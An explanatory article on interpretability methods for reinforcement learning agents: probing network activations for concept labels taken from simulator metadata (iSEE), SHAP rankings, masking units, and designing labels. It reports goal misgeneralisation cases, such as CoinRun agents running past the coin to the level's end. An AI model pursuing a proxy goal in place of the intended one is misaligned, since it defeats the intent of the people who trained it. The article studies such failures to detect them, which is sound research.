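# Testing reinforcement learning agents for concepts recorded as metadata, and what the results reveal about their goals

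## Why reward does not tell us what an agent is pursuing

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment such as a game or a simulated house, and a scoring rule turns what happens into a number, the reward. Training adjusts the agent so that actions which led to more reward become more likely. The agent is now nearly always a neural network, a long series of calculations that uses many adjustable numbers (the weights) to turn an input into an output. Nobody writes a goal into the weights, but one may form there during training. One way to find out whether a goal has formed is to let the trained agent act, record facts about each moment (where it is, whether the target is in view, what it does next) alongside the network's internal activity, and test whether the activity contains information about those facts.

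*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) uses a simple maze task. At each step the agent observes a colour picture of an 8-by-8 maze and moves up, down, left or right. Reaching the target object, such as a red cross, gives a reward of +1 and ends the episode. Each move that doesn't reach it gives −0.1, and the episode also ends after 200 moves. An agent that reaches the cross on its tenth move therefore gets a total reward of 0.1, and one that never reaches it gets −20, so training favours short routes.

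The policy is the trained network that turns the agent's observations, and any memory it keeps, into actions, usually by outputting a probability for each available action. The value function is the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … if the agent continues from its present situation with its present policy, where r₁ is the next reward and γ is a number just under 1 that makes later rewards count slightly less. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the training method that Brown and Young used, is commonly run with an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates the value function. Only the actor selects actions, and the critic's estimates are used to evaluate them during training. When an action turns out better than the critic's estimate, PPO adjusts the weights so that the actor selects that action more often in similar situations.

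Some policies receive only the current observation, so their network's activity can hold information about the past only if that observation reveals it. Others carry information forward from one step to the next, typically through a recurrent network, which takes part of its own earlier activity as input. Their activity can also hold information about the past that the current observation doesn't reveal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that must visit coloured spheres in a 3D world in the right order. The agent follows a partner around the spheres, and keeps to the order after the partner has disappeared.

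### What reward leaves behind

Training uses reward to calculate changes to the network's weights, but reward is usually not one of the network's inputs. Deleting the reward function after training would not change how the agent plays. So it is a mistake to infer the trained agent's goal directly from the reward function, which is not part of the agent.

Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that deep reinforcement learning will not generally produce "reward optimizers", which he defines as agents that reliably prefer reward without the task (getting the reward for eating pizza without eating it) to the task without reward. He later restricted the argument to methods like PPO, which adjust a policy directly and have no model of the environment to plan with. The restriction is needed because a program that searches for the action sequence with the highest predicted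 reward does consult reward, or a model of it, when it acts. The writer gwern, answering the forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target*, says that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms.

Reward may not guide a trained policy even when the policy can observe it. The sphere-visiting agent received its past rewards as an observation, and in training, following its helpful partner had always led to reward. When Shah and colleagues replaced that partner with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent kept following, collected repeated penalties and did far worse than a random policy.

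Training reinforces whatever happened to earn reward in the situations the agent encountered. The agent may therefore have learned the intended goal, a proxy that coincided with that goal throughout training, or a collection of habits with no goal behind them.

### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known case comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov et al., 2018) introduced it to test whether agents can handle levels they have never seen. The character starts at the far left and a single coin lies at the far right, with obstacles in between, some of them moving. Touching an obstacle kills the character. The coin is the only source of reward, and a level ends when the character gets the coin or dies, or after 1,000 steps. A program can generate unlimited levels, so memorising a few routes does not help.

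Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents with PPO on 100,000 such levels for 200 million steps. The agents acted only on the current image, with no memory of earlier ones. The researchers then moved the coin to random but reachable places. The agents still ran, jumped and avoided enemies competently, but they ran past the coin to the end of the level unless they happened to bump into it.

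The group later extended the paper and adopted the term "goal misgeneralisation" from Shah. The extended version, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022), distinguishes two ways an agent can fail in unfamiliar circumstances. In a capability failure, the agent's skill breaks down, for instance because somebody has altered the contrast of its picture. In goal misgeneralisation, the agent keeps its skill and competently pursues something other than the intended goal.

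How often does it happen? The original group published its failure rates as a plot, without printing the numbers. A replication by Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, gives figures, and they need some care. On 50,000 test levels with the coin in random places, the standard agent collected it 59.13% of the time, which sounds like a fair record for an agent that was supposedly ignoring coins. But the coin often lies on the way. A crude script that cycles at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down-right collected it 55.50% of the time. The trained agent's advantage is 3.63 percentage points, and Armstrong and colleagues think it plausible that this comes from avoiding monsters and not getting stuck. They also watched the agent play. In one level it jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin visible on the screen behind it. (Their scoring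 differs from the original paper's, so the two sets of results do not line up.)

Armstrong and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation in terms of the intended reward, R, and some other reward, R′, which here is "reach the right-hand end". It occurs when the policy behaves like a maximiser of R′ in both the training environments and the new ones, while a maximiser of R would behave that way only in the training environments. Shah and colleagues add that the agent must be capable of the intended task, in the sense that a little further training would bring out the behaviour; otherwise the failure is one of capability. The CoinRun agent seems to meet this condition. In the replication, an agent collected the coin 71.70% of the time after only 100,000 further steps with "get the coin" as its estimated reward. That figure comes from developers testing their own proprietary method, but only the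 small amount of further training matters here.

"Reach the right-hand end" is itself a guess about what the policy pursues, and Koch and colleagues tested it in the extended version of their paper by making the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. The critic's estimates were highest just short of the wall, and across 950 images the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them, even though the reward had been for the coin. A researcher who inferred the policy's goal from either the reward function or the critic's estimates would have been wrong.

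It is hard to predict which stand-in a network will learn. Koch and colleagues suspect that their network learned "move right" because it is such a simple pattern of action. In another experiment, they trained an agent to find a yellow gem in a maze, then offered it a yellow star and a red gem. It nearly always went for the star, matching colour rather than shape. But across more than 100 training histories, Brown and Young found that shape usually mattered more than colour.

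More varied training helps if researchers know what to vary. Koch and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2, 3, 6 or 11 per cent of training levels, and the agent ran past it less often as the share rose. But *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that ordinary training on randomly varied gridworlds still produced this kind of failure. Methods that concentrate on levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score were more robust, but did not always find the ideal policy. These results do not show how common the problem is outside the laboratory, and Shah and colleagues point out that researchers built many of the known examples on purpose.

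### Three hypotheses about what the policy contains

So far, "goal" has described behaviour. Koch and colleagues use the word in the sense of the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, on which a system has a goal if describing it that way helps to predict what it does. Shah and colleagues' definition also does not require the network to represent a goal internally. Quite different internal mechanisms could therefore have produced the CoinRun result.

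One hypothesis is that the agent has an explicit internal goal. Part of the network's activity represents an outcome, such as a place to reach, and the rest of the network uses that representation to choose actions. If so, changing the representation should redirect the agent's competent behaviour towards a different outcome. A stronger version, which the literature calls mesa-optimisation, adds that the network searches through possible actions and scores them against the represented objective, which an explicit goal does not require.

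Another possibility is that the policy has several goals and the context determines which one it pursues. Shah and colleagues built a gridworld in which apples earn +1, collisions with monsters earn −1, and shields earn nothing but destroy a monster on contact. They trained one agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, and tested it on 200-step episodes. After destroying the monsters, it kept gathering shields when it could have been gathering apples, although less single-mindedly than while the monsters were alive. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which included stretches without monsters, behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes. Koch and colleagues rewarded their agent only for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and trained it where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, it went out of its way to collect all of them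 before opening the last chest, though half were useless. This experiment is harder to classify because the behaviour fits both a single goal (keys) and two goals in sequence.

The remaining hypothesis is that the agent has no represented goal, only reflexes that make it jump at gaps and otherwise go right. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes agents that thoroughly beat the computer opponent in *Pong*, a table tennis video game, but cannot return the ball once the opponent's paddle is hidden. The agents had probably learned a shortcut, relying on the opponent's paddle because its height tracks the ball's. By the definitions above, this is a capability failure, since the agents no longer play competently, but it shows that a winning record is weak evidence that an agent has anything resembling a plan.

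Better behavioural tests can rule out some explanations of what an agent is pursuing, but not all of them. Brown and Young put their agents in mazes with two objects, in 276 pairings, and recorded which object each agent reached first. Training had not required consistent choices between the objects. Yet when they gave each object a single score per agent, the scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of pairings held back from the fitting. Preferences from a first round of training also persisted through a second round with a different target. This surprisingly orderly behaviour counts against random choice, but a network that simply moves more strongly towards cross-like shapes would also produce an orderly ranking.

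Koch and colleagues also tried a formal measure that compares how well a path fits a goal-seeking agent with how well it fits a fixed table of responses. The measure assigned a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed to paths that led reliably to the wrong place, and 0.0674 to paths that showed a breakdown of skill. The researchers had generated those paths by rule, without a trained network, so the measure distinguishes kinds of movement but does not identify what produces them.

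### Looking inside the network

Behavioural tests cover only the situations somebody thought to stage, and two policies that act alike in all of them may act differently in the next one, so there is a case for looking inside the network. Shah and colleagues hope that doing so could help select models that produce good outputs for good reasons. Neel Nanda, in the post *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems in reverse-engineering neural networks, asks whether these agents model their environment or are a big bundle of learned heuristics, and whether they represent goals at all. He proposes starting with CoinRun, and researchers have since looked inside both a CoinRun agent and a maze-solving one. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines behavioural and internal evidence for a language model moving through a gridworld, and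 finds a coarse internal map that includes the agent's position and the goal's location. By contrast, *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) describes training up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and failing to tell from their weights which task each had learned. It concludes that networks do not directly encode goals. That experiment used simple classifiers and raw weights, so its result does not carry over directly to an agent observed while it acts, but it is a good reason not to assume that there must be a goal to find.

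Activations are the numbers computed inside the network at one time step, unlike the weights, which stay fixed once training ends. A concept is a property that a person can state about the environment, the agent, its past or its future, such as "the coin is visible". A concept label is the value of that concept at one recorded time step. The researcher stores the label as metadata beside the activations and never shows it to the agent. A probe is a separate model trained to predict the label from the activations. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls linear probing a standard method for measuring what a trained network has learned from data.

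## iSEE: testing navigation agents against simulator metadata

Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues (2022), in *What Do Navigation Agents Learn About Their Environment?*, used probes to study agents that find their way around simulated homes. They called their system iSEE (Interpretability System for Embodied agEnts). An embodied agent acts through a real or simulated body and usually sees only what its own camera shows. A simulator suits this kind of study because it already tracks the position of every wall, object and agent to draw the next picture. Researchers can copy those facts out as concept labels instead of annotating recordings by hand.

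### The agents and their memory

iSEE covers two navigation tasks. In PointGoal navigation (PointNav), the agent receives the coordinates of a place and has to go there. In ObjectGoal navigation (ObjectNav), it receives a kind of object, such as "bed", and has to find one. The rules in *A General Purpose Supervisory Signal for Embodied Agents* (2022), a later study of ObjectNav agents, are typical: the agent must end the episode itself, and it succeeds only if it does so within a metre of the object and with the object in view.

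An ObjectNav agent therefore has to explore, recognise the object and stop at the right moment, largely by sight. PointNav depends much less on sight. *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023) reports that PointNav agents without vision reached the goal in 95.1% of episodes in new environments. A probe may find different things in the two kinds of agent simply because their tasks differ.

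Dwivedi and colleagues studied agents trained end to end, which means that a single training process teaches the agent to turn camera images into actions, and nobody programs in a map or a route planner. Agents trained this way can navigate well. *Auxiliary Tasks and Exploration Enable ObjectGoal Navigation* reports that the best PointNav method of its time was a generic network trained on 2.5 billion frames of experience, which outperformed methods with built-in spatial structure. The success of such an agent raises the question of whether it has formed something like a map by itself.

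In agents of this kind, an image network turns each picture into a list of numbers, and a recurrent network combines that list with its memory from the previous step. The updated memory is hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ), where xₜ is everything that reaches the recurrent network at step t. The agent calculates its action probabilities from hₜ. Each number in hₜ is the activation of one unit, which Dwivedi and colleagues call a neuron. iSEE examines these activations, which is sensible because in this design a fact about the surroundings can affect the next action only through hₜ.

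The group's released code and data, *iSEE* (2022), cover two image networks for each task, a ResNet (a deep image-recognition network) and a simpler one called SimpleConv. A researcher can compare the four trained agents to check whether a finding holds for both networks or only one.

### From recorded episodes to a probe

The researcher first runs the trained agent through episodes and, at every step, saves the values of its memory units and the simulator's metadata. This produces a large table with one row per time step, one column per unit and one column per concept. One concept in Dwivedi and colleagues' data records whether the agent could move to the spot two grid squares directly ahead of it. Another records whether the target is visible.

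A separate probe, built from gradient-boosted trees in iSEE, then learns to predict each concept from the units. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in a number. Boosting builds many small trees in sequence, fitting each to the errors left by the earlier ones.

Suppose that a memory has only two units, A and B, that there are four recorded steps, and that the concept is the agent's distance from its starting point in metres. (The numbers are invented.)

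| Unit A | Unit B | True distance | First guess | After tree 1 | After tree 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | 1 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| low | high | 3 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| high | low | 5 | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| high | high | 11 | 5 | 8 | 10 |

The first guess is the average distance, 5 metres. The true distances differ from it by −4, −2, 0 and +6. The first tree splits the cases by whether A is high. It subtracts 3 where A is low and adds 3 where A is high, because those are the average errors in the two groups. The second tree splits by B and fits the remaining errors, subtracting 2 where B is low and adding 2 where B is high. Every prediction is then within a metre of the true distance.

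The remaining errors (+1, −1, −1, +1) depend on the combination of A and B. A tree that tests A and then B can remove them, but no sum of separate corrections for A and for B can. Boosted trees can also respond to a unit being in the middle of its range, which a linear probe cannot do because it only multiplies each unit by a weight and adds the results. In practice, boosting uses many more trees and usually applies only a fraction of each tree's correction. For a yes-or-no concept, such as whether the target is visible, the trees' outputs add up to a score that a formula converts into a probability.

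An untrained network with random weights still preserves some of the information in the image, and a flexible probe may be able to recover it, so a good prediction alone doesn't show that the agent learned anything in training. The released code therefore compares each trained agent with an untrained agent of the same design. The difference between their scores is the part due to training.

### Which units the probe relies on

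Once a probe predicts a concept well, iSEE ranks the memory units by how much they contribute to the probe's predictions. The ranking uses SHAP values, which are based on the Shapley value, a method from cooperative game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. Here the players are the units, and the payout is the difference between the probe's prediction at one step and its average prediction.

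Imagine revealing the units' values one at a time and noting how far each revelation moves the expected prediction. The size of the movement depends on the order, so a unit's Shapley value is its average over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of units that excludes unit i. Here n is the total number of units, |S| is the number in S, and v(S) is the expected prediction when only the units in S are known.

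If further trees have made the predictions exact, the prediction for the last row of the example is 11. Before either unit's value is known, the expected prediction is 5. Learning that A is high raises it to 8, the average of 5 and 11, and then learning that B is high raises it to 11, so each unit contributes 3. In the other order, B raises it from 5 to 7 and A from 7 to 11. Averaging over the two orders gives 3.5 for A and 2.5 for B, which add up to the 6 metres between the average and the prediction. The absolute contributions average 3 for A and 2 for B across all four rows, so A ranks first. Working through every set of units would be infeasible with hundreds of them, but a much faster method exists for trees.

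These values explain the probe rather than the policy. Suppose a third unit, C, always had the same value as A. The trees could use A throughout and never test C, which would then get a SHAP value of zero, even though the policy might be using C and ignoring A. A high rank makes a unit a good candidate for further testing, but the policy may also use units that rank low.

Other researchers have applied Shapley values to the agent itself. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) uses them to explain an agent's actions, the return expected from those actions, and estimates of that return. In *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents*, Janny, Poirier and colleagues (2025) studied a PointNav agent that they trained in simulation and ran on a real robot. They treated the types of input as the players and the agent's navigation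 performance as the payout. The agent relied heavily on odometry (the robot's measurement of its own movement from its wheels) and depth scans, and much less on colour images. This result does not show where in the network the information sits or in what form, which iSEE's ranking is meant to identify.

### Masking the top-ranked units

The last step is to mask the units that were useful to the probe and test whether the agent needs them. Masking a unit means overwriting its value with one that carries no information about the current situation, while leaving the rest of the network unchanged. The agent then acts with the altered memory. Because the memory feeds into the calculation at the next time step, a small change can build up over an episode.

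Dwivedi and colleagues report that masking critical individual units dramatically changed the agents' behaviour. The rest of iSEE reads information out, and a probe can succeed on information that the policy never uses. If masking a unit changes what the agent does, the policy was using that unit for something.

Even if masking a unit makes the agent perform worse, the agent may not have been using that unit for the concept in question. One unit can carry information about several things at once, and a network may behave badly whenever part of its memory is overwritten. A natural control is to mask the same number of low-ranked units. The type of behaviour that changes also matters. If the unit matters because it carries information about free space, masking it should make the agent bump into furniture. If it matters because it carries information about the target's visibility, the agent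 should walk past the target or stop in the wrong place. A general fall in the success rate would be consistent with either explanation, and with many others.

The experiments by Janny and colleagues show why the success rate is a crude measure. They erased their robot's entire memory at regular intervals. Each time, they also restated the goal relative to the robot's new position, since the agent may have been using its memory to keep track of where the goal was. The robot reached its goal in 85% of episodes with erasure every 30 seconds, and in 75% with erasure every 3 seconds. The erasures made it lose track of where it had already been and get stuck. But their standard procedure also clears the memory once, when the robot comes within two metres of the goal. With only that reset, the robot succeeded every time, and without it the success rate was 40%. Janny and colleagues link the lower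 rate to the agent deciding too early that it had arrived. Each setting had 20 episodes at most, so the exact percentages mean little, but erasing the memory clearly helped when done once near the goal and hurt when done at regular intervals.

### What the agents encode

Dwivedi and colleagues found that their navigation agents encode which nearby positions they can reach, whether the target is visible, and how far they have progressed from the starting point. Some of these findings suggest more than others about what the agents have learned.

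Reachability is the most obviously useful, and Dwivedi and colleagues connect it with avoiding obstacles. But the current image often shows whether the way ahead is clear, so an agent could encode that without remembering anything. The space behind the agent, which is out of the camera's view, is a better test of memory. *A General Purpose Supervisory Signal for Embodied Agents* used labels very similar to iSEE's for 36 spots around the agent, in twelve directions at distances of 1, 1.5 and 2 metres. It compared an ordinary ObjectNav agent with one also trained to make its memory match a diagram of the objects it had seen and their arrangement. Free space was easier to decode from the second agent's memory in every direction, especially behind the agent.

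Target visibility matters mainly for ObjectNav, where the agent needs to know when the object has come into view so that it can stop. A PointNav target is a set of coordinates, so there is nothing to see. The same study found that stopping is a weakness. In one set of test homes, the ordinary agent ended 45.0% of its episodes wrongly, compared with 14.9% for the agent with extra training. The memory of the agent with extra training also gave better predictions of which objects were visible.

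Training an agent to predict which objects were visible did not make it better at finding them. The study also trained an agent to make these predictions at every step, and it succeeded in 54.8% of episodes, compared with 62.4% for the ordinary agent. The paper suggests the extra training didn't help because most objects are out of view most of the time, so the correct answers were overwhelmingly "not visible".

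Progress from the starting point is harder to interpret. Agents tend to get further from where they began as an episode goes on, so a probe could estimate the distance fairly well from a memory that only counted steps. To show that the agent tracks its position, the probe has to do better than one given only the step number, or do well on episodes in which the agent doubles back.

Finding the target's distance and direction in an agent's memory means different things in the two tasks. A PointNav agent receives its goal's location as an input, so finding that location in its memory may show only that the input reached it. The agent that Janny and colleagues studied was also deliberately trained to hold this information, through an extra output that predicted the goal's position relative to the robot and learned from correct answers supplied by the simulator. An ObjectNav agent gets no such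 help. Before it has seen the target, it can at best guess the location, perhaps from how homes are usually laid out, so a successful probe would be much more interesting.

### What the simulator's records leave out

iSEE doesn't require any change to the agent. The researcher records a finished policy, so the probe cannot have altered what the policy learned, and the same recordings can serve for any number of concepts. The labels are as exact as the simulator, which matters most for facts that a person watching the agent's camera couldn't supply, such as whether there is room to stand behind it. And boosted trees can find information that a linear probe would miss. The price of that flexibility is that the probe may be working out the concept for itself from simpler ingredients in the memory.

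The larger limitation is that a probe can only find concepts that someone has recorded in the metadata. A simulator records positions and objects, but not the concepts closest to what an agent is trying to do. Someone would have to write a rule to derive "this room has already been searched" from the agent's path, and there may be no obvious rule for "the agent has given up on this route".

A concept that the simulator records may still be the wrong one. Koch and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow gem, but it turned out to prefer a yellow star to a red gem. The target was always both yellow and a gem during training, so in recordings from that period a probe for "the gem is visible" would have scored exactly as well as a probe for "something yellow is visible". iSEE's target-visibility label has the same weakness. It can show that an agent's memory registers the presence of whatever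 reliably accompanies the target in the recorded episodes, but not whether that is the target itself. The researcher needs episodes in which only one of the two is present, and a separate label for each. A simulator makes both easy to produce, but the researcher must first suspect that the agent may be tracking something other than the target.

### Later work

Several later studies resemble iSEE, although it is harder to show that iSEE influenced them. *A General Purpose Supervisory Signal for Embodied Agents* came out six months after iSEE and does not cite it. Its method differs in two useful ways. It uses linear probes, which were enough to show the difference between the two agents, and it records both agents' memories along the same routes. A separate exploration program chose these routes by visiting one object after another in about 2,500 simulated houses. When each agent chooses its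 own route, one may get a better probe score simply because it spent its time in easier places. A shared route removes that possibility, but it also means recording the agents in situations they might never have reached on their own.

Janny and colleagues trained a probe on simulated homes to predict, from the agent's memory, which parts of the surrounding 3-by-3-metre square were occupied. They then applied it to memory recorded on a real robot. The predicted maps matched the actual building well, even around doors and transparent walls, but had large errors in the area that the robot's depth sensors couldn't cover. So exact labels from a simulator can be useful for studying an agent in the real world, at least when its training prepared it for that.

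How to interpret such findings is still unsettled. *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (2025) still calls it contentious whether a navigation agent's memory encodes the geometry of its surroundings or merely stores brittle associations between what it sees and what it does. *Behavioral Analysis of Vision-and-Language Navigation Agents* (Yang, Majumdar and Lee, 2023) instead tests the behavior of agents that follow written instructions. It changes the situation in ways that target one skill, such as stopping or turning, and measures how the agent's predicted actions change. This tests directly whether the agent has the skill, without assuming anything about how the network stores information, but it doesn't show what the network represents when it succeeds.

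*What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026) describes recent instruction-following agents built around vision-language models, which are large networks trained on images and text. It finds few analyses of the inner workings of instruction-following agents, and none of those it reviews covers this newer kind. iSEE's trees and SHAP values would work on any table of activations, but the newer agents may not have a single compact memory like hₜ through which everything passes. A researcher would first have to decide which of their many activations to record.

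## Choosing and computing concept labels

Before training a probe, a researcher must choose which concepts to label and write code to produce the labels. A label may copy a value the simulator stores, give the result of a calculation on the current state, summarize what has happened so far, or record what the agent did later. The source of the label affects what a successful probe can show about the agent's goals.

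### Where labels come from

Researchers can copy labels directly from a simulator's state, such as an object's coordinates or, in iSEE, whether the target is visible. If a probe can predict one of these labels, the agent registers something it could be pursuing. This is weak evidence of a goal, because an agent can register a coin without pursuing it.

Other labels have to be computed from the state. Dwivedi and colleagues computed whether the agent could reach each of a set of nearby spots. In CoinRun, a researcher could similarly compute the number of steps to the coin and to the right-hand wall, giving a label for each of two competing guesses about the agent's goal. If a probe recovers the distance to the wall but not the distance to the coin, that is some evidence that the agent is heading for the wall.

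Labels computed from the past, such as whether the agent has already visited its current location, test for memory as long as the current observation doesn't reveal the answer. An agent that has to do several things in order needs some record of what it has done. But a record of visited places could equally support a simple habit of avoiding them.

Labels can also describe the future. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They labeled each square with the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, or "never", so they could fill in the labels only after the episode had ended. A probe that predicts such labels reveals more about the agent's goal than one that predicts facts about its surroundings. But an agent's future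 can be predictable even if it has no plan. If it always turns left at walls, a probe can predict the next left turn from the position of the next wall. To provide evidence of a plan, the probe therefore has to predict the labels more accurately than one that receives only the observation.

### Reading labels from an Atari console's memory

*Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (Anand, Racah et al., 2019) introduced the Atari Annotated RAM Interface, which automatically labels every frame of 22 Atari 2600 games. The console had only 128 bytes of working memory, and each game had to keep its important changing facts there, including the positions of characters, the clock and the current room. Emulators give access to those bytes but not to their meanings, so the researchers worked out the meanings from annotated copies of the games' code.

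The games have just over 300 labels in total, from five in *Pitfall* to 41 in *Asteroids*. *Pong* has six: the two coordinates of the ball, the position of each paddle, and the two scores. Most labels are positions, but some are specific to a game, such as whether each brick in *Breakout* is still there. *OCAtari* (2023) points out that raw memory values do not by themselves describe the objects on the screen, and it processes them into a list of objects with categories. A concept such as "the ball is coming towards my paddle" would need a further function.

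Anand and colleagues mainly wanted to compare ways of learning from images without reward, but they also tried their labels on agents trained with PPO for 50 million frames. For each label, a linear probe predicted the byte's exact value out of 256 possibilities. They scored the probes by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a probe finds most cases of a value and is usually right when it predicts that value. The average F1 was 0.27 for the trained agents, compared with 0.11 for always guessing the most common value and 0.38 for an untrained network of the same design. In *Pong*, the F1 for the trained agent was only 0.09, even though it won by the maximum of 21 points.

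The researchers call these results preliminary, and they don't show that the *Pong* agent was unaware of the ball. Training may have discarded details that don't affect play. The label also records the ball's exact height, but an agent may need to know only whether the ball is above or below its paddle to play well. A probe for that simpler concept might have succeeded where a probe for the exact height failed.

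### Writing concept functions for small chess boards

In *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts*, Hammersborg and Strümke (2022) computed their concept labels with four functions, each of which takes a position and returns yes or no. The functions test whether the player is in check, whether the player can capture the opponent's queen, whether the player has more pieces, and whether checkmate is available. They trained one agent on a 4-by-5 board and another on a 6-by-6 board, both of which need far less computing power than full chess. They probed the agents with a method that other researchers had developed for AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess program.

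No collection of recorded games exists for such small boards, so the researchers had saved versions of their agents, from every stage of training, play one another, choosing moves with some randomness. They sampled a tenth of the positions and continued until they had 250,000 positive and 250,000 negative examples of each concept. As a check, they trained probes on random labels, and these probes did no better than chance.

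On the smaller board, probes could detect material advantage early in training and the threat of checkmate after about 50 of the 100 rounds. They could detect being in check only weakly throughout training, even though the agent learned to draw almost every game, which is the correct result on that board. A concept that a chess teacher would consider essential may therefore be hard to find in a competent player. On the larger board, probes could detect material advantage and the threat of checkmate before the agent had learned anything. Hammersborg and Strümke think this is because the larger network passes on more of its input intact.

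A concept's name does not fully specify the function that computes its label. The paper's list of concepts defines material advantage as having more pieces than the opponent, but its discussion of the results refers to the value of the pieces. A player with a queen against two pawns has fewer pieces but is far ahead in value. The list also describes the checkmate concept as checkmate being available, while a caption describes it as the opponent being able to give mate. These descriptions define different labels, and a probe's score applies only to the one the code computed.

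Hammersborg and Strümke note that a researcher should ideally be able to define a concept in code, which may be difficult in more complex environments. Even when this is easy, two different functions can return the same labels.

### When two labels coincide

Imagine an agent that moves one square at a time, horizontally or vertically, around an empty 5-by-5 grid. Throughout training, the goal lies in the top-right corner. Write each square as (column, row), counting from the bottom left, so that this corner is (5, 5). The researcher has one function for the number of steps to the goal and another for the number of steps to the corner. (The example is invented.)

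| Recording | Agent | Goal | Steps to goal | Steps to top-right corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | (1, 1) | (5, 5) | 8 | 8 |
| Training | (5, 2) | (5, 5) | 3 | 3 |
| Test | (1, 1) | (1, 5) | 4 | 8 |
| Test | (5, 2) | (1, 5) | 7 | 3 |
| Test | (3, 4) | (1, 5) | 3 | 3 |

The two labels are always equal in the training recordings, so training a probe on either one produces the same probe. Neither more data nor a more powerful probe can separate the labels.

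For the test recordings, the researcher moves the goal to the top-left corner and applies the existing probe without retraining it. When the agent is at (1, 1), a prediction near 4 suggests that the probe relies on activity that tracks the distance to the goal, and a prediction near 8 suggests activity that tracks the distance to the other corner. The last row can't distinguish these two cases because both distances are still 3, so the researcher needs positions where the labels differ. A prediction that matches neither label may only mean that the unfamiliar situation produced unfamiliar activations.

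Even a clear result shows only which signal this probe picked up, and the agent may encode both. To check, the researcher can record the agent with the goal in many places and train a new probe for each label. If every combination of agent square and goal square is equally common, the two distances are uncorrelated in this grid, so a probe can't score well on one by picking up the other. A trained agent won't cover the combinations evenly on its own, particularly if it always heads for the same corner, so the researcher may have to choose its starting squares.

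Some pairs of labels in real games are almost as hard to separate. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* reports a 99.6% correlation between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle in *Pong* over 100,000 frames of random play. A probe for the ball's height would therefore do well on an agent that tracked only the opponent's paddle.

### Rare labels, neighbouring steps and changing policies

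Many labels have the same value nearly all the time. In Sokoban, the agent will never push a box off most of the squares, so most labels are "never". If a coin is visible in 5 steps out of 100, a probe that always predicts "no" is right 95% of the time without having learned anything.

Bush and colleagues dealt with this by using macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for each possible answer. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of the probe's predictions of that answer that are correct, and R is the share of the true cases that it finds. In the coin example, "no" has P = 0.95 and R = 1, which gives 0.97. "Yes" scores 0 because the probe never finds a case. The macro F1 is therefore 0.49, despite the 95% accuracy.

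Another solution is to change the data. Anand and colleagues dropped labels that hardly varied, and Hammersborg and Strümke used equal numbers of positive and negative positions. Equal numbers make it easy to see whether a probe beats chance, but they can make the probe look more reliable than it would be in ordinary play. If a concept holds in 1 position out of 100, a probe that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of position will give about eleven false alarms for each correct detection.

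Capable navigation agents rarely bump into things or retrace their steps, so Dwivedi and colleagues had too few examples of these events. They therefore recorded the agents' activations along routes chosen by people, who deliberately bumped into things and made mistakes. This also let them compare different agents on identical routes. The method wouldn't work for labels about the agent's future actions, because a person, not the agent, chose the actions on these routes.

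If the researcher shuffles all the recorded steps before dividing them into training and test data, most test steps will have a close neighbour in the training data, because consecutive steps of an episode are nearly identical. A probe can then score well by matching neighbours. The problem is worst for labels that stay fixed for a whole episode, such as the goal's position. A hundred episodes of 50 steps give 5,000 rows but only 100 independent examples of a goal's position. A flexible probe may learn to identify each episode from some incidental feature and output the goal position that episode had in the training data.

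The researcher should therefore assign whole episodes to either training or testing, and whole levels if several episodes share a level. Dwivedi and colleagues tested their probes in rooms they had not used for training. Bush and colleagues ran 3,000 training episodes and 1,000 test episodes on separate sets of levels. Anand and colleagues made sure no frame appeared in both the training and test data, which rules out exact copies but not near-duplicates.

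Researchers often probe several checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved at different stages of training, to see when a concept appears. Whether a chess player is in check depends only on the position, so Hammersborg and Strümke could use the same labelled positions for every checkpoint. Labels about future actions also depend on what the checkpoint does. From the same Sokoban position, an early checkpoint may wander about while a later one pushes the nearest box left, so "this box will go left" is true only for the later one. The researcher therefore has to run each checkpoint on its own episodes and compute the labels again. The scores are then harder to compare, because a later checkpoint may behave more regularly, which makes its labels easier to predict. Retraining the observation-only probe for each checkpoint shows how much of any improvement comes from that.

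### Choosing concepts that affect decisions

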